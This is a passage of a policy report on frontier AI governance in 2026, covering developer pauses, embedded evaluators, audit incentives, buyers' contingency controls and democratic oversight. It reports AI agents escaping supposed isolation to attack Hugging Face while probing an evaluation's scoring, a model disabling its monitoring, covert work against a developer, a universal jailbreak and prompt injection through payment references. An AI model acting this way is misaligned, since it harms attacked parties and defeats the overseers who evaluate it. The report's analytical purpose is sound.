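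If the penalty applies only to A, A waits but B still gains by releasing, so A ends up with 2 and B with 8. The dangerous model comes out anyway, and A is worse off than it would be with no rule. This is Anthropic's case against promising to pause when other developers have not. It is also an argument for regulating at the US level, because US law reaches all five of the largest developers, though a Chinese company could still release a dangerous model while they wait.

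Companies that face the same choice repeatedly have another way out. Each can wait as long as the other does, and release in every round after the other first releases. A company that releases first then gets a payoff of 8 in that round and 4 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. With these numbers, waiting is at least as good as releasing if a developer values each round at least half as much as the one before. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and most of the relevant work happens inside the other's data centres.

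### Why they paused all the same

The model predicts that no developer will wait, but both leading developers did. One reason is that a developer loses much less by pausing some kinds of training for two weeks than by giving up a release and letting a rival sell a better model for half a year. Even so, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

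Carrying on would have been risky too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a legal claim. Another break-in would have added to the possible claims and frightened business customers who give agents access to their own systems. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, managers at both companies also had reason to fear what officials might do next. In the formal model, these risks act as a private penalty on going ahead, and waiting becomes the better choice if the penalty exceeds 2.

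Developers also face pressure from their staff. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connects the summer pauses with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which employees of AI companies had asked governments to help slow development. Amodei describes using the same pressure on competitors. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

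None of this proves why the managers acted as they did. They may simply have thought that continuing was dangerous. But legal claims, lost customers and alarmed staff tend to follow an incident with identifiable victims, so they put less pressure on managers when a danger has not yet hurt anyone, as with a model that could help design a pathogen.

Anthropic's delay until January is the best evidence that a developer will wait without an incident. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, which makes it harder to explain as marketing for the stock-market listing. Some people had read Amodei's September essay that way, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company that had just completed a record share sale.

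All of Anthropic's known pauses came after it dropped its promise to pause. The old promise may have mattered less than its critics thought, or Anthropic's models may only now have become dangerous enough to require a pause.

People can only guess whether a longer pause by one company would spread to others. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant gave it a "very low chance of cascading into a global pause" and pointed out that Anthropic could try it only once. The reply was that staying in the lead helps only if Anthropic would make powerful AI safe in time and whoever overtook it would not. Anyone who doubts either of those conditions has less reason to worry about Anthropic losing the lead.

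### Asking governments to set the pace

Developers cannot easily arrange a common delay by themselves. A competitor can break an informal agreement. In the United States, companies that agree with each other to hold back products also risk an antitrust case. Governments could solve both problems by setting the same rule for everyone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand it, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three steps. Developers would first accept embedded evaluators. Those in democracies would then agree on safety standards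 and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states, although their compliance would be hard to verify.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the plan. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto. The executives were asking for the penalty on both players, but the two governments best placed to impose it had turned them down.

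OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested on 22 November that a limit be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower scores are better. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring their models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores on a logarithmic version of the measure. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further major changes at around 0.68 to 0.7.

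A common measure would help developers see what their rivals are doing, and OpenAI has published its own scores as a first step. But Pachocki acknowledges that developers test on different data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity changing. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when he made it.

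On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements that an effective law should contain. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei treats them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state rules. Zvi doubts that the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are anywhere near good enough, and thinks that by competing at the frontier the company pushes its rivals to go faster too. Even if he is right, a law that bound Anthropic and its competitors alike would be an improvement, because Anthropic could then wait longer than six weeks without losing its lead to OpenAI.

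## How outside auditors and evaluators check a developer from within

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with continuing access inside a developer to test its models and practices. Admitting them is the first step in Amodei's September plan. He promised to do this at Anthropic, and Altman promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By December both companies had appointed evaluators, but OpenAI's had much less access than Altman had promised.

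### What an outside check needs

An outside check can fail for five reasons. The evaluators may not see enough, or may not understand what they see. They may owe their income or appointment to the developer. The developer may be able to keep their findings from the public. And a published finding may change nothing if nobody has to act on it.

Many evaluators have only "black-box" access, meaning they see only a model's answers to their questions. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with academics on a paper arguing that a rigorous audit also requires looking inside the model to learn why it behaves as it does. Checking the company requires still more access. If a developer claims to monitor all its agents, evaluators can't confirm that by questioning the model, but they might by reading the company's logs and talking to its engineers.

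Even competent evaluators work with immature methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said test results often reveal little about other settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford called evaluating several interacting agents "a mess". A bad result, such as a model disabling its monitoring, is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. It shows that this can happen, while an evaluator who finds nothing may have tested the wrong settings.

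On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They said that no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

### Six days at OpenAI

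After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two people from METR and one from Redwood investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

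The investigators still told the public much more than it would otherwise have known. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked, rather than steal the answers.

The case was favourable for outside investigators because the victim of the attack could give its own account and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet. An evaluator looking for an incident that nobody outside the developer has noticed would need much longer than six days. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are a reason for a second evaluator to repeat METR's work, especially when METR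 assesses Anthropic or one of its rivals.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will cover how models behave and how strong their safeguards are. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises embedded evaluators "access comparable to an employee's", so that they can watch training, follow decisions about release and speak directly to staff. With this access, they could verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

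Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. This appears to break the researchers' condition against other significant business. Accenture helps companies deploy AI, so it could lose sales if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe.

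Anthropic's best defence is that few independent groups are large enough for the job. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, a nonprofit that would use its own funds. METR, which has no commercial stake, could then check some of Faculty's conclusions.

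### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups:

- Apollo Research is to send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
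- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of these assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

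According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access covers a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use, and the models' raw chains of thought, which are the text they produce while working on a problem. The announcement says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

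Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

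By 4 December Apollo was complaining about the pilot's scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that is right, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models would work against the company, as the pilot was meant to establish.

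### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would leak trade secrets to competitors. This concern is fair because the details that explain why a model is dangerous may also explain how to build it.

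Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic can block a report by an evaluator it pays. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text but redacts confidential information.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, limits what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Without either, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

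Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public will therefore learn least about the newest systems, which were involved in several of the year's incidents. But Transluce will give its complete report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This comes closer than anything else in the pilots to putting a finding in front of someone who can act on it, though the committee has no published duty to respond.

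OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers often accept such a delay so that criminals do not learn of a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute still depends on developers for access to their models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*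 (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

Repeating a test after the repair would have settled the question, but the institute has no right to do so. The table applies the five tests to the 2026 arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six days on site | Like an employee's, according to Anthropic | Selected models, records and staff | Whatever developers agree to supply |
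| Competence | Strong, but three people for a vast record | Large firm, new to this role | Specialists in each subject | Strong |
| Pay and appointment | METR takes no company money, but OpenAI invited the team | Anthropic chooses and pays | OpenAI chooses, and Transluce takes no pay | Government pays |
| Freedom to publish | Full findings in August, with no known veto | Unclear, since Anthropic may approve reports | Own conclusions, with redactions | Publishes findings, but on models that developers supply |
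| Someone obliged to act | Nobody | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody, though a committee gets one full report | Nobody, since no British law lets it block a release |

### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for a board committee, internal controls to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

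The accord brings in Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had not joined the Paris Call. But it doesn't set terms for funding, access or reporting, so a signatory could hire a firm to read its policies for a week and claim to have kept the promise. Trump encouraged companies to use auditors but gave no official the power to reject an inadequate audit.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping the accord. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. Anthropic had chosen Accenture before it signed the accord. Both companies also already had a board-level safety committee, so the accord required little new from them. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced comparable evaluators by early December, though all six signatories plan minimum internal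 standards for January.

California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its pilots. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is slow and begins after the damage, but unlike the accord or the pilots, it allows a court to order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

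### What happened when banks paid for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated how likely investors were to get their money back. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so the banks needed good ratings.

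Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions, but from the 1970s the sellers of securities paid. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so an agency that was too strict would lose the fee. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade, triple-A, in 2006.

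The ratings were also too generous because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An honest agency with the same model would have made many of the same mistakes, but competition for fees gave the agencies little reason to look for such errors.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which improved supervision of the credit rating agencies. It created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the agencies every year, made them disclose more about their methods and past accuracy, and required rules to keep sales staff from influencing ratings. The Senate had voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, instead of letting the banks choose. The final act replaced this with a study, and the commission never set up the board, so the banks kept choosing and paying the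 agencies.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' honesty depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

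AI evaluation is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, and only a few groups can do it well. But governments could copy the method by collecting a levy from frontier developers and letting a public agency choose the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding in principle, and under this arrangement it would have to accept an evaluator it had not chosen.

### Laws that turn audits into duties

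Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. They will not be able to end the arrangement after a bad report, as OpenAI could with its pilots. But Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months, so an annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its safety framework than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor will have an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do with the issuers that pay them.

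Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Certification would be voluntary, but this legal protection could attract companies that ignore a code of conduct. However, the private bodies would compete for developers' business and might do so by being lenient, as the credit rating agencies did. The attorney general could withdraw a lax body's approval, but only after noticing the problem, and in the meantime injured people might find it harder to win compensation.

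The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to it. This would give the state a record of who does this work and who has done it badly, though it would not make auditors competent. Enrolment would be most useful alongside a duty to hire an auditor, like the one in Illinois, because a company under that duty has a reason to look for an undemanding auditor.

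These measures work well only if an official has to respond to a bad audit. NPR reports that METR's November findings on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. If the law required a response, a regulator would have had to decide by a fixed date whether the findings required action.

### Checks that need no invitation

Outside researchers can test a released model without the developer's permission, though they may break its terms of use and lose their accounts. At a 2024 workshop of researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, many speakers wanted legal protection for such work, similar to what computer security researchers already have. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability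 Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Legal protection would not help outside researchers test models that have never left the company, so the public depends on employees for those.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the company's response. An engineer in another role who discovers a danger may have to rely on more general employment law.

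OpenAI also has an internal policy that bans retaliation, confirms the right to report to government agencies and offers an anonymous telephone line. AIWI, which advises people inside AI companies, warns that internal reporting carries its own risks. It cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This shows that an internal channel doesn't guarantee protection, but not that going to a regulator is safer, because most employees probably tell their managers first.

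In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the three did break the rules, employees who saw them dismissed will hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo or METR.

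SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. Legislators could add state-approved evaluators if they agree to keep trade secrets confidential. An OpenAI engineer could then tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week without first asking OpenAI for permission.

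## What companies that buy frontier models can control

Most companies that depend on a frontier model will never have an evaluator inside the company that built it. A bank, hospital or manufacturer usually rents access over the internet, often through a cloud supplier, and cannot see how the developer trained the model. It can still decide where to use the model, who checks the answers and what to do if access ends.

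### A bank whose fraud checks stop overnight

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses older software to flag suspicious payments and a single American frontier model to examine them. The figures are invented. The software flags 20,000 payments a day, and 200 of them are fraudulent. The fraudulent payments average €1,500 each, and the model catches nearly all of them. One Friday night the developer cuts off its foreign customers on the US government's orders, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

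The bank's 60 analysts can each examine 50 payments a day, or 3,000 in total. If the older software's ranking helps them find half of the frauds, the other 100 get through and cost €150,000 a day, or €2.7 million over the 18 days that the June controls lasted. The bank could instead hold the 17,000 payments that nobody has examined, but nearly all of them are legitimate, and customers would miss their rent. The bank can't hold instant payments, which EU rules require it to complete within ten seconds, so it would have to refuse them or let them through.

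A prepared bank would keep a list of every place it uses the model. The fraud team knows about its own checks, but the same model may also summarise complaints or run inside software from another supplier. Each use needs a named owner with the authority to switch it off. Otherwise the fraud team and the IT department may each wait for the other to act.

Before relying on the model, the bank tests it on old payments whose outcome it knows. It counts the frauds the model misses and the legitimate payments it blocks, and checks whether a fraudster can manipulate the model by writing instructions in the payment reference. The bank has to repeat these tests whenever the developer changes the model.

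According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a company can prove that it has human review by showing a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating the problem and a record of what happened. At the Frankfurt bank, the trigger might be a doubling of blocked payments within an hour, and the owner would then suspend automatic blocking. The bank also logs each payment, the model's version and answer, and any human correction, so that it can test a replacement on the same payments and compare the results.

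The cheapest fallback is an older model from the same developer, but the bank loses that too if an order covers the whole company. A model from a second American developer protects against one company's failure, but not against a wider American order. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers is the safest from withdrawal because nobody can switch it off remotely, but it may catch less fraud, and the bank must pay for the hardware.

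Other banks may need the same fallback at the same time. EU RegCORE's *UNGA 81 And Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this "concurrency risk". If fifty banks lose one model and all turn to its nearest rival, the rival may not have enough computing power for them. A bank that has paid to reserve capacity is in a much better position than one that has only opened an account with the rival.

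The bank's contract can require notice before the developer retires or changes a model, a report within a day of any security incident that might affect the bank, and a refund if service stops. But a contract cannot make a developer disobey its government, so a promise of 90 days' notice gives the bank little protection if the government orders a change that takes effect the same evening.

Finally, the bank needs to practise switching to the fallback. Twice a year, it could turn the model off at a quiet hour, send the payments to the fallback, and measure how long the switch takes and how many known frauds the fallback misses. A drill can uncover serious problems, such as a usage limit on the standby account that is far too low.

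### Which of these controls the law requires

Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

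The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. The Frankfurt bank will therefore owe the high-risk duties when a model assesses loan applicants, but not when it checks payments for fraud. Some lighter duties already apply more widely. The bank must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made less strict. The Act's transparency rules, which affect customer-facing tools such as chatbots, kept their start date of August 2026, according to Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026*.

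The same regulation gives some buyers a right to the developer's cooperation. If the bank builds its own credit-scoring system on a frontier model, it becomes the system's provider, and the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will supply. This duty covers open-source general-purpose models too. However, the law leaves the details to negotiation, and a medium-sized bank will have much less bargaining power than the developer.

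The most important law for the fraud checks is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes them responsible for the technology they rent, which almost certainly includes a model they access over the internet. The table shows how DORA and the other rules apply to the Frankfurt bank.

| Control | Status for the fraud checks | What the rules require |
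| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Law | DORA requires a register of contracts with technology suppliers |
| Named owner | Partly law | DORA makes the bank's management responsible, but an owner for each model is good practice |
| Testing before use | Partly law | DORA requires tests of important systems, but sets no accuracy standard for a model |
| Human review | Mostly guidance | The AI Act will require it for credit scoring, and data protection law may for some automated decisions |
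| Logs | Partly law | DORA requires records of incidents, while the AI Act's six-month rule covers only high-risk uses |
| Second supplier | Guidance | DORA requires an exit plan for important services, but not a standby contract |
| Contract terms | Law | DORA requires terms on service levels, help with incidents and termination, plus notice and audit rights for important services |
| Drill | Law in general | DORA requires yearly tests of continuity plans, but does not specify the loss of an AI model as a scenario |

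DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the technology suppliers that matter most to finance. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19 companies, which includes the main American cloud suppliers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a listed supplier ignores the supervisors' recommendations, national authorities can ultimately make banks suspend their use of its service.

Mayer Brown's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers* describes a separate British framework with the same purpose, the critical third parties regime. One example of the danger is the cloud failure that affected numerous financial firms in October 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In July 2026, the Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft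 and Oracle. Regulators can now demand information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. But this oversight covers only the systemic services they provide to finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may later need to designate specific AI firms. Designation could oblige a developer to plan for outages and warn banks about them. It would not let the Bank of England decide what the developer trains, and it could not override an American export order. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that British banks remain responsible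 for their own due diligence, risk management and contingency planning.

The rules on losing access to a model are less detailed for hospitals and manufacturers than for banks. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires hospitals and some manufacturers to plan for continuity and supply-chain security, but they have to work out much of what DORA specifies for banks themselves.

Companies that buy frontier models can use two voluntary guides. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and controls on suppliers. An accredited body can certify that an organisation follows it. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the same year, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.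 It recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from third parties. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework.

Developers can also obtain the ISO certificate, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's procedures, but it does not establish that Claude is safe for a particular task or will still be available next month.

### How many buyers have such controls

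The survey evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from companies that sell help with AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,491 people for *The state of AI* (2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said staff reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said staff checked a fifth of it or less. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations for the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, published by IBM, which sells governance software. The report found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. All 600 had suffered a data breach, so they were probably less careful than average.

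Finance appears to be ahead, at least formally. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

The Hiroshima reports of October 2026 are more recent, but they come from organisations that volunteered, so they probably make buyers in general look better than they are. None of these sources shows how many companies could replace a model within a day.

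### What the G7's finance and cyber groups have done

G7 finance ministries have treated frontier models mainly as a weapon that criminals might use against banks. In a communiqué of 19 May, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2026) said that their Cyber Expert Group was mapping the risks and opportunities of AI for cybersecurity and would, where appropriate, improve information sharing and identify best practices. The passage doesn't mention a specific model, but Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, cited Mythos when she described the agreement, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day* (2026).

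Four weeks later, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked the group for the same two things in almost the same words. The experts had already begun the work, and the leaders gave it political backing. Regulation Tomorrow's *Managing AI-related cyber risks* (2025) points out that the group's earlier paper on AI, from September 2025, set no guidance or regulatory expectations.

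In October the finance ministers went further and agreed to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated attack. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that the ministers will use the results to revise their manuals and may invite private banks. The Japanese official who described the plan mentioned only AI-driven attacks. With little extra work, the ministers could also rehearse the sudden loss of a widely used model, using the events of June as a realistic scenario.

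In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a separate group of national cybersecurity agencies, commended a list of minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", a document that sets out what a system contains. Buyers can require these elements in their contracts. If researchers find a flaw in one component, a bank with this document can quickly check whether its fraud system is affected. The group also said that governments should expect technology vendors to secure the products they sell to small firms. Neither statement obliges developers to act.

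Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In an August letter summarised by the FSB (2026), he called on authorities to support the safe release of frontier models and on financial institutions to make sure that they and their critical suppliers can recover from disruption.

### Whether large buyers could demand more

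A buyer can control how it uses a model and how much it depends on it, but not what the developer trains, tests or releases. A bank that refuses to buy a dangerous model is still exposed to it, because criminals may use the model to attack the bank's systems. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April British financial authorities and firms called the sector prepared for Mythos and similar models. By October a deputy governor of the Bank of England was saying that banks could no longer assume their defences were immune to AI-enabled attacks.

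Individual banks have little bargaining power. Even if fifty of them each spent $50 million a year with Anthropic, their combined $2.5 billion would be less than 4% of its annualized revenue in late 2026. Banks would have more bargaining power if hospitals, manufacturers and government departments made the same demands, or if the developer needed well-known banks as customers to reassure its other customers.

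European banks and insurers already audit cloud suppliers jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, so each doesn't have to send its own inspectors. A similar group for frontier models could ask for prompt incident reports, summaries of safety tests, advance notice of changes and reserved capacity in an emergency. Developers might accept, since answering one group is less work than answering fifty banks. Competition authorities would probably be more comfortable with a shared contract template than with a joint agreement not to buy.

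Governments can also bargain on behalf of buyers. Katayama has been negotiating with the United States to get Japan's major financial institutions access to advanced models, according to The Nation's *G7 to discuss AI cyber defence standards for financial institutions*. She also expects the G7 to discuss common security standards for banks that use or face such models. But Japan is asking for access, which makes it harder to impose conditions on the companies that would provide it.

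Buyers' interests also differ from the public's. A bank wants its model to be accurate, secure and available, so it has good reason to press for incident reports. It has much less reason to ask a developer to delay a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and it may object if it loses a service it relies on because of a safety problem. When the US government cut off Fable 5, the customer that went to court wanted the order struck down. Organised buyers could therefore make developers more reliable suppliers but also make it more expensive for them to withdraw a dangerous model.

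## Whether company structures can replace democratic oversight

Boards, trusts, embedded evaluators and large customers can all restrain a frontier developer to some degree, but the people whom a model might harm don't choose any of them. How much this matters depends on what gives anyone the right to make decisions that endanger others. Political philosophers debated that question long before frontier AI, and several technology companies have since tried to give the public a role in their decisions. In the autumn of 2026, an Australian parliamentary inquiry tested how much elected politicians can obtain from a foreign developer.

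### The argument against substitution

The case that company structures cannot replace democratic oversight has four premises:

1. People who bear serious risks from other people's decisions have a right to a say in those decisions.
2. To have a say, people must be able to authorise those who decide, demand reasons from them, contest their decisions and remove them.
3. A company can grant the public these abilities, but it can also withdraw them.
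4. If a company can withdraw the public's control over it, the public does not really have control.

It follows that a company cannot replace democratic oversight with anything it grants, however well the arrangement works.

The right to a say in decisions needs limits. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), thought that letting everyone affected by a decision take part in it was probably the best general principle available. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the case of a woman who receives four proposals of marriage. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The premise avoids this objection because it covers only serious risks that someone imposes on others. Everyone has a claim not to die from a pathogen that a model helped to design, while no suitor has a claim to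 marry the woman.

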